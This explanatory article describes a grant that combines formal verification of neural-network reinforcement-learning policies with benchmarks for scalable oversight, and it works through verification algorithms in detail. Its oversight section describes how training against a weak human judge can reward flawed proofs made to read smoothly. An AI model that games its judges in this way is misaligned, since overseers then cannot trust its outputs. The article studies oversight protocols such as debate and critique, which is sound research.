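# Verifying reinforcement-learning policies at scale, and benchmarks for oversight from human to superhuman ability

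## The two tasks and the background they need

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given range. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Both address the problem that people want to rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can check case by case. A 2024 research grant combined the two.

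An aircraft's collision-avoidance system is one example of what can be verified. Every second, the system reads five numbers: the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's bearing and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. A neural network uses these numbers to advise turning left, turning right or holding course. The verification task is to prove that the network never advises a left turn when the intruder is close and on the left. The proof has to cover every combination of distance, angle and speed within the stated limits, including those no engineer thought to simulate.

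For the oversight task, suppose someone with school mathematics asks a language model to prove a theorem and gets six pages of argument in which every line looks reasonable. The reader has to accept or reject the proof, but cannot follow the step on page four where the mistake would be if there is one. The task first requires a procedure that makes the reader's verdict more reliable, such as having a second model point out errors. It then requires a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, to test whether the procedure works and continues to work as the gap in ability between the model and the reader grows.

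### Where the pairing comes from

The grant came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker focused on technical AI safety. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants over that period and accepted 19.3% of applications. The full table of grants, which Zhang posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a six-month stipend of $35,468 for Roman Soletskyi, awarded in April 2024. Its stated purpose is "verifying neural network scalability for reinforcement learning" and creating a benchmark for scalable oversight from human to superhuman ability, for eventual publication.

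Grantees usually wrote these descriptions themselves when they applied, and this one is loosely worded, since it literally refers to verifying scalability. Soletskyi probably meant to make verification scale to larger networks of the kind reinforcement learning produces, and his later work fits that reading. In *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024) trained small classifiers that come with a proof of safety, named safe reinforcement learning as the eventual application, and acknowledged the fund's support.

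Their paper contains no oversight benchmark, and Soletskyi does not appear to have published one elsewhere. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) has a similar aim but is by other researchers. The fund was also supporting other oversight projects at the time, including a $62,150 stipend for Yoav Tzfati to test debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge, on simple mathematics problems. The fund no longer takes applications and has been replaced by the Transformative AI Fund, according to EA Funds' notice *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

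### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to high reward. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) begins with the standard formal description, which uses discrete time steps. At step $t$, the agent receives a state $s_t$, a description of its situation, and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, usually with some randomness, and returns a numerical reward $r_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run.

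The agent's aim is to make the return as large as possible. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$g_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

A policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to an action or, more generally, to probabilities over actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

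That objective is an average, so a policy can score well despite rare disasters. Suppose the designers of the collision-avoidance system set a penalty of 1,000 for a near miss and 1 for a needless turn, since pilots stop listening to a system that keeps raising false alarms. If one policy causes one more near miss than another in every 10,000 encounters, its average penalty rises by 0.1 per encounter. If it also makes one fewer needless turn in every five encounters, its average penalty falls by 0.2. It therefore has the higher return, and training selects for it. With a larger penalty for near misses, it would take more avoided turns to offset each one, but the trade would still be possible. This is why Soletskyi and Dalrymple want a formal certificate alongside the policy instead of relying on the reward for safety.

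For small problems, the agent can keep a table with a value for every state and action. But Go has around $10^{170}$ states, and a robot or an aircraft has a continuum of them. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that generalises from the states the agent has visited to those it has not. In deep Q-learning, one common design, the network takes in a state and outputs a score for each action, which estimates the return that would follow. The policy takes the action with the highest score. The requirement "never advise a left turn" then becomes an inequality in which some other action must score higher than "left" for every state in the region.

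### Networks of ReLU units

The networks in question are mostly feedforward, which means that numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction only. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

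With $L$ hidden layers, an input $x$ and an output $f(x)$, the whole computation is

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_l = \mathrm{relu}(W_l x_{l-1} + b_l) \ \text{ for } l = 1, \dots, L, \qquad f(x) = W_{L+1} x_L + b_{L+1}.$$

A ReLU unit is either off, and outputs zero, or on, and passes its input through unchanged. If we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear function, and its largest value over a box of inputs is easy to find. The difficulty is the number of on-off patterns, which can be as high as $2^n$ for a network with $n$ units, or about $10^{72}$ for 240 units.

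### Why testing is not enough

An engineer could run the network on many inputs and look for a wrong turn. Finding one would prove the property false, but finding none would be much weaker evidence that it is true.

Suppose a million independent test inputs produce no failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about three in a million. At that rate, a system that gives advice once a second would advise a wrong turn roughly every 93 hours of close encounters. Even this weak assurance holds only if inputs in service follow the same distribution as the test inputs.

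Testing on a regular grid does not solve the problem. With a hundred values per input, five inputs give $10^{10}$ grid points, which a computer can check, but forty inputs give $10^{80}$, which is far too many. And no matter how fine the grid is, testing its points does not establish what happens between them unless there is a limit on how fast the output can change.

Failures also tend to occur where random samples seldom land. Soletskyi and Dalrymple use an artificial dataset from earlier work, in which every point lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a classifier has to tell which. A network trained on it in the ordinary way can reach a perfect score, but a search that follows the slope of the network's output uphill will still find many points in the inner region that the network places on the outer sphere, so the perfect score is not evidence that such points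 are absent.

An image classifier runs once per picture, but a reinforcement-learning policy runs at every step of a trajectory, and each action affects which states come next. A small early error can therefore lead the agent into states that the testers never tried.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network has a given property. Landers and Doryab give the general form of such a property: for every input $x$ in a region $X$, the network's output $f(x)$ lies in a set $Y$. The verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

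A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. A tiny network shows the difference. Take one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, two ReLU units, and the output

$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x).$$

This is the absolute value of $x$, so its maximum is 1. Suppose a verifier computes a range for each unit separately. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier concludes that their sum lies between 0 and 2. Every true output falls inside this range, so a verifier that relies on it is sound. But it is also incomplete, because it cannot prove that $f(x) \le 1.5$, although the property is true. The separate ranges leave out the fact that the two units are never active at the same time.

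A complete method can split the problem into $x \ge 0$ and $x \le 0$. The network is linear on each half and its maximum on each is 1, so the property holds. Two units require only these two cases, but hundreds may require an astronomical number. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, and no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. Much of the research on verification looks for ways to trade precision against computing time.

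Soundness matters more for safety than completeness. A sound but incomplete verifier wastes computation on properties it cannot settle, but its proofs are correct, whereas an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous policy. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that never reaches an answer is sound. The usefulness of a sound verifier therefore depends on how often it reaches one.

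### Scalable oversight

Language models also learn by reinforcement, but nobody can measure the quality of an essay or a proof the way one measures the distance between aircraft. Developers therefore base the reward on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and a separate network learns to predict which answers they will prefer. Training then adjusts the language model, which is the policy, using the network's predictions as the reward.

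Such training can teach only what the judge can recognise as good. Suppose the judge approves a correct proof with probability $p_1$ and a flawed one with probability $p_0$. If approval earns a reward of 1, a correct proof earns $p_1 - p_0$ more on average than a flawed one. An expert might approve 95% of correct proofs and 10% of flawed ones, which gives a difference of 0.85. The reader with school mathematics might approve 80% of both. The difference is then zero, and the reward carries no information about correctness, however many verdicts the developers collect. If flawed proofs are easier to produce, or if the model has learned to make them read more smoothly than correct ones so that $p_0$ exceeds $p_1$, training favours flawed proofs. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* treats this dependence on the judge's ability as a basic limitation of the widely used alignment techniques.

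*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". Supervision becomes difficult well before systems reach that level. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), applies the term "scalable oversight" to any task where expertise, cost or time limits human evaluation. For example, an expert with ten minutes to check a six-page proof has much the same difficulty as an amateur with a week.

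The proposed remedies are oversight protocols, fixed procedures by which the overseer (a person, or a weaker model standing in for one) reaches a judgement. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, lists debate; critique, in which a model points out possible errors in a solution; and prover-verifier games, in which a strong model must produce solutions that a weaker one can check. All of them rely on the hope that judging an argument with help is easier than producing it or judging it alone. Researchers want benchmarks to test whether this is true, and for how large a gap in ability.

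### What the tasks share and where they part

Both tasks avoid checking every case individually. Verification proves a single statement about all the inputs. An oversight benchmark tests the procedure used to judge answers. If a protocol leads overseers to the right verdict on problems where the experimenters know the answer, that is a reason to trust it on problems where nobody does. This inductive evidence is weaker than a proof because it depends on the new problems resembling the old ones in whatever respect made the protocol work.

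Verification offers certainty, but unlike oversight, it requires someone to write down the property to be proved. For ordinary software, the goal is often to prove full correctness, meaning that the program computes the intended function. Landers and Doryab point out that this makes little sense for a neural network, because engineers use networks when they cannot write down the intended function. Engineers can write down a fragment of it, such as the rule about left turns, but the proof then covers only that fragment.

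Oversight is for cases where people cannot specify even a useful fragment of the goal. In a post on the forum LessWrong, juan v says oversight deals with goals that are hard for humans to specify, and concludes that researchers cannot study it directly on the tasks they care about, because they would not know whether the system had achieved the goal. They use stand-ins instead, chiefly sandwiching, an experiment in which the model knows more than the overseers but less than the experts who score the result.

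The border between the two kinds of task can move, and it has moved furthest in mathematics. Anthropic has announced that its model Claude wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem over 11 days, largely on its own. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. A reader with school mathematics does not have to follow such a proof, but somebody still has to read the formal statement at the top and decide whether it is the intended theorem.

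## Stating the property a policy must satisfy

A proof about a policy also depends on the formal statement of the property, and writing that statement is the first step of verification. For a single decision, the statement has three parts, which Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write as a triple $\langle f, X, Y \rangle$: the network $f$, the input region $X$ and a set $Y$ of unsafe outputs. The policy violates the property if some input $x$ in $X$ gives an output $f(x)$ in $Y$. Landers and Doryab instead use $Y$ for the permitted outputs, so readers have to check which convention a proof follows.

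The survey's example is a robot that navigates by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The policy reads the lidar distances and numbers describing where the goal is. It outputs three scores, $y_0$ for driving forward, $y_1$ for turning left and $y_2$ for turning right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. When an obstacle is directly ahead, the policy must not choose "forward", even if the sensor readings are slightly wrong.

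Let $\hat{x}$ be the noise-free input in this situation, and suppose noise changes each number by at most $\epsilon$. Then

$$X = \{x : |x_i - \hat{x}_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i\}, \qquad Y = \{y : y_0 \ge \max(y_1, y_2)\}.$$

$X$ is a box with $\hat{x}$ at its centre. $Y$ includes ties, since a robot that breaks ties in favour of "forward" would hit the obstacle. The survey defines $Y$ as the unsafe outputs but prints the condition as $\max(y_1, y_2) > y_0$, which describes the safe ones. A verifier given that condition would report every correct turn as a violation and pass a policy that always drives forward.

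### Safe, unsafe or unknown

Many verifiers, like the one that computed a separate range for each ReLU unit, work with a set $R$ that contains every output the network can produce on $X$ and usually some that it cannot. They can reach three verdicts:

- Safe, if $R$ and $Y$ have no point in common.
- Unsafe, if the verifier finds a concrete input $x$ in $X$ with $f(x)$ in $Y$.
- Unknown, in all other cases.

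Suppose the verifier computes that the score for "forward" lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and the score for "left" between 0.5 and 0.9. "Left" then always scores higher, and the policy is safe. If the upper limit for "forward" is 0.6 instead, the ranges overlap and the verdict is unknown. There may be an input where "forward" scores higher, or the two scores may rise and fall together so that "left" always scores higher. The verifier can search for a counterexample, or split $X$ into smaller boxes and compute the ranges again.

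The survey's own definition for this method is that the policy violates the property if and only if $R$ lies entirely inside $Y$. Only half of this is right. If $R$ lies inside $Y$ and $X$ is not empty, every input gives an unsafe output, so there is a violation. But a policy that drives forward at one point of $X$ and turns everywhere else also violates the property, and most of its outputs lie outside $Y$. The correct statements run in one direction only:

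$$R \cap Y = \emptyset \ \Rightarrow\ \text{safe}, \qquad R \subseteq Y \text{ and } X \ne \emptyset \ \Rightarrow\ \text{unsafe}.$$

A partial overlap settles nothing, because the network may never produce the outputs in the overlap.

### Writing it down in VNN-LIB

Most verifiers read the network from a file in a format called ONNX and the property from a text file in a format called VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, supplied the precise grammar and meaning that the first version lacked. For a robot with four inputs, the core of the file would look like this:

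```
(declare-network policy
  (declare-input X real [1,4])
  (declare-output Y real [1,3]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.08))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.12))
; ... two such lines for each of the other inputs
(assert (and (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,2])))
```

The file describes a counterexample, an input in the region with an unsafe output. If no such input exists, the query is unsatisfiable ("unsat") and the property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention for the field's annual contest. But *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli) uses "SAT" for a property that holds, so the term has opposite meanings in the two papers.

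The word `real` in the file lets the verifier treat the network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. Computers round, so a property can hold for the exact network but fail for the one that runs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) cites work that found such failures in networks that had been certified assuming real-number arithmetic. One precaution is to require a margin, so that "forward" must lose by more than the largest possible rounding error.

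Loosening the conditions is riskier. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, so one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the loosened one, and the judges could have to accept both answers. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet the limits exactly.

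### Four kinds of property

The survey sorts methods by whether they analyse a single decision, to check robustness or safety over a region, or a sequence of decisions, to check safety along a trajectory or whether the policy reaches a goal. Analysing a sequence requires much more knowledge of the environment.

Robustness means that small changes to one particular input have only small effects on the output. Cordeiro and colleagues write it as

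$$\|x - \hat{x}\| \le \epsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \|f(x) - f(\hat{x})\| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } x.$$

For a policy with a few discrete actions, the natural robustness property is that noise does not change the chosen action. The only information the verifier needs about the environment is how large the noise can be. However, the property does not require the action to be a good one. If the policy turns left at $\hat{x}$, a robustness proof also shows that it will avoid the obstacle under noise, but the same property can be proved of a policy that drives forward into the obstacle.

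Safety over a region covers a whole class of situations. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that must turn left whenever an obstacle is close on its right and the other directions are clear. Their region includes every situation where the distance on the right is between 0 and 0.07 metres and all other distances are above 0.07. The 0.07 figure is the smallest measured distance at which the robot can still avoid a collision by turning away at top speed. The verifier needs no model of the robot's motion because the engineer has already accounted for it in this number, but the verifier also cannot detect whether the number is wrong. If the robot later carries a heavier load and needs 0.10 metres, the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees that the robot can avoid a collision.

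It is also hard to know when a list of such rules is long enough. Researchers often test verifiers on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Corsi and colleagues examined a model that satisfied all 15 standard ACAS properties. They compared its advice with the correct action in a set of dangerous situations and still estimated a collision rate of 0.56%.

Safety along a trajectory addresses collisions directly. If $X_0$ is the set of starting states and $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ the set of collision states, the property is

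$$s_t \notin S_{\text{unsafe}} \quad \text{for every } s_0 \in X_0 \text{ and every } t \ge 0.$$

The verifier now needs a transition relation, a rule for which states can follow which. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) recommends a more permissive rule when the exact one is too complicated. If the rule allows every possible transition and some impossible ones, a proof of safety still holds, but a counterexample may contain an impossible step.

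In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) stated this kind of property for ACAS Xu. The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart and must never come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The analysis found collisions even under assumptions that favoured the system, namely perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every instruction and an intruder that flies straight. One-step rules such as "turn if the intruder is dead ahead and approaching" do not exclude collisions, because they leave out how the aircraft moves and what the network advises a second later.

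A robot that never moves avoids every wall. Corsi and colleagues saw something close to this early in training, when their agents met the safety properties well because they stood still or circled one spot. The remedy is to require that the policy reaches a set of goal states $G$ and avoids danger on the way:

$$\text{for every } s_0 \in X_0 \text{ there is a } T \text{ with } s_T \in G \text{ and } s_t \notin S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

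The environment model must not be too permissive. If it lets another vehicle block the corridor forever, no policy can satisfy the property.

Eliyahu and colleagues found this imbalance between caution and progress in a policy for a variant of Pensieve, a system that chooses the resolution of streamed video. They checked runs of two to eight steps and found no case where the policy kept choosing high resolution on a very poor connection. For every length, however, they found a run where it never left the lowest resolution on an excellent connection. They suspect that the reward penalised interruptions too heavily.

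The survey also separates formal from probabilistic methods. A formal proof rules out every violation in the region or along the trajectories, while a probabilistic guarantee bounds the probability of one. Probabilistic methods need a description of how often inputs or disturbances occur, and the survey notes that early methods made restrictive assumptions about noise. Some methods return the set of all violating inputs instead of a yes-or-no answer, so engineers can see where to retrain or override the policy.

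### What makes a property expensive

A larger region is harder to verify because the limits on the outputs become looser and overlap more often, so the verifier has to cut the region into more pieces. The number of inputs that vary matters even more. Halving every input's range once gives $2^d$ boxes for $d$ inputs. That is 32 boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, 4,096 for the twelve inputs of the wheeled robot in Corsi and colleagues' tests, and about a billion for the 30 inputs of Aurora, a policy that sets the sending rate of internet traffic. Good verifiers avoid cutting every input, but in the worst case the number of boxes still grows exponentially with $d$.

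An engineer can reduce the computation needed for verification by fixing some inputs or narrowing their ranges, but the proof then covers fewer cases. Eliyahu and colleagues did this for Aurora. They defined an excellent connection partly by a delay between 1.00 and 1.01 times the lowest delay seen so far, and they call such constants fairly ad hoc. Repeating the query with several limits would show how much the result depends on them.

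To check $k$ successive decisions, Eliyahu and colleagues joined $k$ copies of the policy into one network, which raises the worst-case verification time from about $2^n$ to $2^{kn}$ for a policy network with $n$ units. One property they checked was that Aurora, whose network has only 48 units, must not maintain its sending rate forever while losing many packets. On a single processor thread, the check took seconds for up to three steps, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven or eight. At nine steps, it had not finished after 24 hours.

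### Proofs that hold and are still useless

If $X$ is empty, every statement about all its members is true. Suppose a robot's software scales distances so that 1 stands for one metre or more, and an engineer who wants "at least three metres" writes that the input is at least 3. If the file also limits the input to between 0 and 1, no input meets both conditions, and the verifier reports that the property holds for any network. To check for this, the engineer can delete the condition on the outputs and run the query again. If the verifier still finds no input, $X$ is empty.

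Without the limit of 1, the region would contain only points that the policy never receives. A region can also include values that cannot occur together. Pensieve reads both the download time and the throughput of recent pieces of video, which depend on each other, but a box lets them vary independently. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a similar problem with yes-or-no inputs coded as 0 and 1, where a box includes meaningless values such as 0.97. To check for these problems, an engineer can place the simulator in situations that the property should cover and see whether the resulting inputs fall in $X$. Counting visits during ordinary runs is not enough, because a region with no recorded visits may be the one that needs a proof. In a pole-balancing task, Corsi and colleagues found the violations in states that the policy rarely met in 10,000 episodes.

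A condition can also refer to the wrong quantity. Engineers think in metres and degrees, but the network receives rescaled numbers in a fixed order. A mistake in the scale or the order produces a valid file that states a different property. ACAS Xu adds a further difficulty because it has 45 networks. It selects one based on the previous advice and the time until vertical separation is lost, so a proof about one network does not cover the other 44.

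The unsafe condition is just as easy to get wrong, because the engineer has to negate the requirement by hand. In the navigation example, "forward" is unsafe if it scores at least as high as "left" and at least as high as "right". With "or" in place of "and", scores of 0.5 for "forward", 0.9 for "left" and 0.1 for "right" would count as a violation, although the robot turns left.

Software can remove some of these errors. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) presents an algorithm that translates a specification, including changes of variable, into the low-level file. The engineer can then write the property in physical units, though the stated conversion still has to match the one in the deployed software. An easy test is to pass a few known situations through the deployed software and confirm that the dangerous ones fall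 inside $X$ and the harmless ones outside. Another is to replace the policy with one that always drives forward and check that the verifier reports a violation, because the file is wrong if it doesn't.

The statement of a property over time includes a model of the environment, which can also be wrong. *Case Study* (2019) describes racing-car controllers that researchers verified and then ran on a real car. With all reflective surfaces covered, the car drove safely about 90% of the time, and lidar faults caused the remaining crashes. It crashed more often when the surfaces were uncovered, because reflections gave false distances that the verified model did not include.

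Engineers can check the model by recording real runs and testing every observed reading and change of state against it. The proof does not cover any recorded step that the model forbids. Delays need checking too. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) proposes curves that show how performance changes with delay and noise. If a policy fails at a delay that the car's computer sometimes produces, a proof that assumes instant reactions is not enough. The engineer then has to widen the model and repeat the proof, which may no longer succeed. The racing researchers reproduced the lidar faults in simulation but could not train a controller that coped with them.

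## Bounding what a network can output

To prove a property, a verifier needs a number that the network's output can never exceed anywhere in the input region. One small network is enough to show how the main algorithms find such a number and why the cheaper ones can fail. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between $-1$ and $1$, and two ReLU units:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = \mathrm{relu}(z_1) + \mathrm{relu}(z_2).$$

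The property to prove is $y \le 2.5$. It is true because the maximum of $y$ is 2, reached for example at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$. In a real policy, $y$ would usually be the difference between two action scores, such as "forward" minus "left", and the threshold would be zero.

### Interval propagation

The cheapest method carries a lower and an upper limit through the network, layer by layer. Landers and Doryab give the rule for a weighted sum. If the $i$-th term has weight $c_i$ and lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the sum lies between

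$$\sum_i \min(c_i l_i,\, c_i u_i) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i \max(c_i l_i,\, c_i u_i).$$

A bias shifts both limits. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so it turns the range $[l, u]$ into $[\mathrm{relu}(l), \mathrm{relu}(u)]$.

In the example, $z_1$ and $z_2$ both lie between $-2$ and $2$, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2 and $y$ lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 2.5, the method fails. The output could reach 4 only if $z_1$ and $z_2$ were both 2, which is impossible because the first needs $x_2 = 1$ and the second needs $x_2 = -1$. The method misses this because it treats the ranges of $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately.

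Interval propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. But its bounds get looser with each layer, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

### Linear relaxation

A tighter method keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. That is easy for a ReLU unit whose range does not cross zero. If $l \ge 0$ the unit is always on, if $u \le 0$ it is always off, and both cases are exactly linear. If $l < 0 < u$, the unit is undecided, and the verifier replaces it with a straight line that lies above it:

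$$\mathrm{relu}(z) \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The line joins the points $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$ on the graph of the ReLU. The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above this line. The gap between them is widest at $z = 0$, where it equals $-ul/(u-l)$. For a range of $[-2, 2]$ the gap is 1, but for $[-0.1, 2]$ it is less than 0.1. It is therefore worth using a lot of computation to narrow the ranges of the hidden units.

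In the example $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so $\mathrm{relu}(z_i) \le z_i/2 + 1$ for both units. Adding the two lines and substituting the inputs gives

$$y \le \frac{z_1 + z_2}{2} + 2 = \frac{(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2)}{2} + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The bound has improved from 4 to 3 because substituting the lines into the output makes $x_2$ cancel. If the verifier took the maximum of each line separately, it would get $2 + 2 = 4$ again. CROWN and its descendants, the best-known verifiers of this type, substitute backwards from the output through every layer to the inputs. They need $l$ and $u$ for each hidden unit before they can draw its line. Finding those limits takes a backward pass for every layer, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

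The bound of 3 still does not prove the property, and no other choice of line for each unit would help. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, both $z_1$ and $z_2$ equal 1, so each unit outputs 1, but the lines allow each to output 1.5. To exclude this, a relaxation has to constrain the two units jointly. Some verifiers add cutting planes, which are inequalities that link several units. Semidefinite bounds also capture relations between units, but they take more computation.

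### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If a case's bound is low enough, that case is finished. Otherwise, the verifier splits it again. The verifier has proved the property once every case is finished.

One way to split is on whether an undecided unit is on or off. In every case, each unit then has an upper line $a_i z_i + b_i$. An off unit has $a_i = 0$ and $b_i = 0$, an on unit has $a_i = 1$ and $b_i = 0$, and an undecided unit in this network has $a_i = \tfrac12$ and $b_i = 1$. Substituting the inputs gives

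$$y \le (a_1 + a_2)\,x_1 + (a_1 - a_2)\,x_2 + b_1 + b_2.$$

Each input lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the largest value of the right-hand side is

$$|a_1 + a_2| + |a_1 - a_2| + b_1 + b_2.$$

| Case | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | undecided | undecided | $1 + 0 + 2 = 3$ |
| $z_1 \le 0$ | off | undecided | $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 1 = 2$ |
| $z_1 \ge 0$ | on | undecided | $\tfrac32 + \tfrac12 + 1 = 3$ |
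| $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \ge 0$ | on | on | $2 + 0 + 0 = 2$ |
| $z_1 \ge 0$, $z_2 \le 0$ | on | off | $1 + 1 + 0 = 2$ |

The case $z_1 \le 0$ is finished after one split. The case $z_1 \ge 0$ still has a bound of 3, so the verifier splits it on the sign of $z_2$, and both parts have a bound of 2. The three finished cases cover all inputs, which proves $y \le 2$ and therefore $y \le 2.5$. Three cases are enough for the four combinations of signs because $z_1 \le 0$ covers two of them. In large networks, whether the search finishes depends on such savings.

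The alternative is to cut the input region into smaller boxes, which narrows the range of every unit. Cutting the example at $x_1 = 0.5$ gives linear bounds of about 2.14 and 2.4 on the two boxes, which also proves the property. Cutting along $x_2$ instead needs three boxes to prove it. The difference hardly matters with two inputs, but a bad choice of cuts can multiply the number of boxes at every level.

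Input cuts can also fail when a property is only just true. To prove $y \le 2$, the verifier would have to prove it on the box around the corner $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Unit 2 is undecided in that box however small the box is, so the bound always stays slightly above 2.

### How α,β-CROWN makes this fast

α,β-CROWN is a verifier that combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. The α and β in its name are numbers that it adjusts to tighten the bounds.

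The α values set the lower lines. If a unit enters the output with a negative weight, an upper bound on the output needs a lower bound on the unit, and $\mathrm{relu}(z) \ge \alpha z$ is valid for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The example has no negative weights, but it does if we change the plus sign to a minus. Then

$$\mathrm{relu}(z_1) - \mathrm{relu}(z_2) \le \frac{z_1}{2} + 1 - \alpha z_2 = \left(\tfrac12 - \alpha\right)x_1 + \left(\tfrac12 + \alpha\right)x_2 + 1.$$

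With $\alpha = 1$, the right-hand side is at most 3, which is too loose to prove that the output is at most 2.5. Lowering $\alpha$ to $\tfrac12$ reduces the bound to 2, which is enough. For $\alpha$ above $\tfrac12$ the bound is $2\alpha + 1$, which has a positive slope, so reducing $\alpha$ tightens it. α,β-CROWN uses such slopes to adjust $\alpha$ for all the units at once, much as gradient descent adjusts weights when training a network. It can stop at any time, because every $\alpha$ in the permitted range gives a valid bound.

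The β values bring in the condition that defines a case. The table above treats $z_1 \le 0$ as a reason to switch unit 1 off, but then takes the maximum over the whole box, including points where $z_1 > 0$. That did no harm in the example. Suppose, however, that another network had the output $2x_1 + x_2$ in the case $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. Over the whole box the maximum is 3. For any $\beta \ge 0$, the term $-\beta(x_1 + x_2)$ is never negative within the case, so adding it leaves a valid upper bound:

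$$2x_1 + x_2 \le (2 - \beta)\,x_1 + (1 - \beta)\,x_2.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the right-hand side is $x_1$, and the bound falls from 3 to 1, which is the true maximum here. König (2025) notes in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that bound-propagation methods in general cannot handle such conditions.

All the cases use the same weights and the same sequence of calculations, and differ only in their lines and multipliers, as in the rows of the table. A graphics processor (GPU) can therefore bound a large batch of cases at once, whereas an exact solver usually works through a separate optimisation problem for each. *VNN-COMP 2026*, Ladner and colleagues' report on the annual verification competition, reproduces the team's own description, which lists further components, including cutting planes and, for smaller networks, an exact solver that starts from the optimised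 ranges.

### Exact solving

Mixed-integer programming optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints while requiring some variables to be whole numbers. To encode an undecided ReLU with input $z$ and output $r$, we add a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge z, \qquad r \le ua, \qquad r \le z - l(1 - a).$$

If $a = 1$, these constraints force $r = z$ and $z \ge 0$, so the unit is on. If $a = 0$, they force $r = 0$ and $z \le 0$, so it is off. The encoding is exact, so the solver returns the true maximum of 2.

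A mixed-integer solver first lets $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, because that problem is easy to solve. The largest possible $r$ is then $u(z - l)/(u - l)$, the same line as before. In the example, the solver therefore starts from the bound of 3 and then branches on the values of $a$. It usually takes much longer on each case than α,β-CROWN but gets a tighter bound.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines logical reasoning about cases with arithmetic. An SMT solver looks for a counterexample, here an input with $y > 2.5$. Reluplex, published in 2017, and its successor Marabou build on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints. They first ignore the link between each ReLU's input and output. An assignment such as $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ with both ReLU outputs at 1.3 then looks acceptable, although the true outputs at that point are 0. The solver tries to repair the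 mismatch and splits on a unit when repairs do not settle the matter. In the example, each of the three cases ends in a contradiction:

- If $z_1 \le 0$, unit 2 alone would have to output more than 2.5, but its maximum is 2.
- If both units are on, $y = 2x_1$, so $x_1$ would have to exceed 1.25, but its limit is 1.
- If unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off, $y = x_1 + x_2$, which cannot exceed 2.

No counterexample exists, so the property holds. Marabou also uses the known ranges to deduce that some units must be on or off, so it doesn't need to split on them.

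### Why the problem is NP-hard

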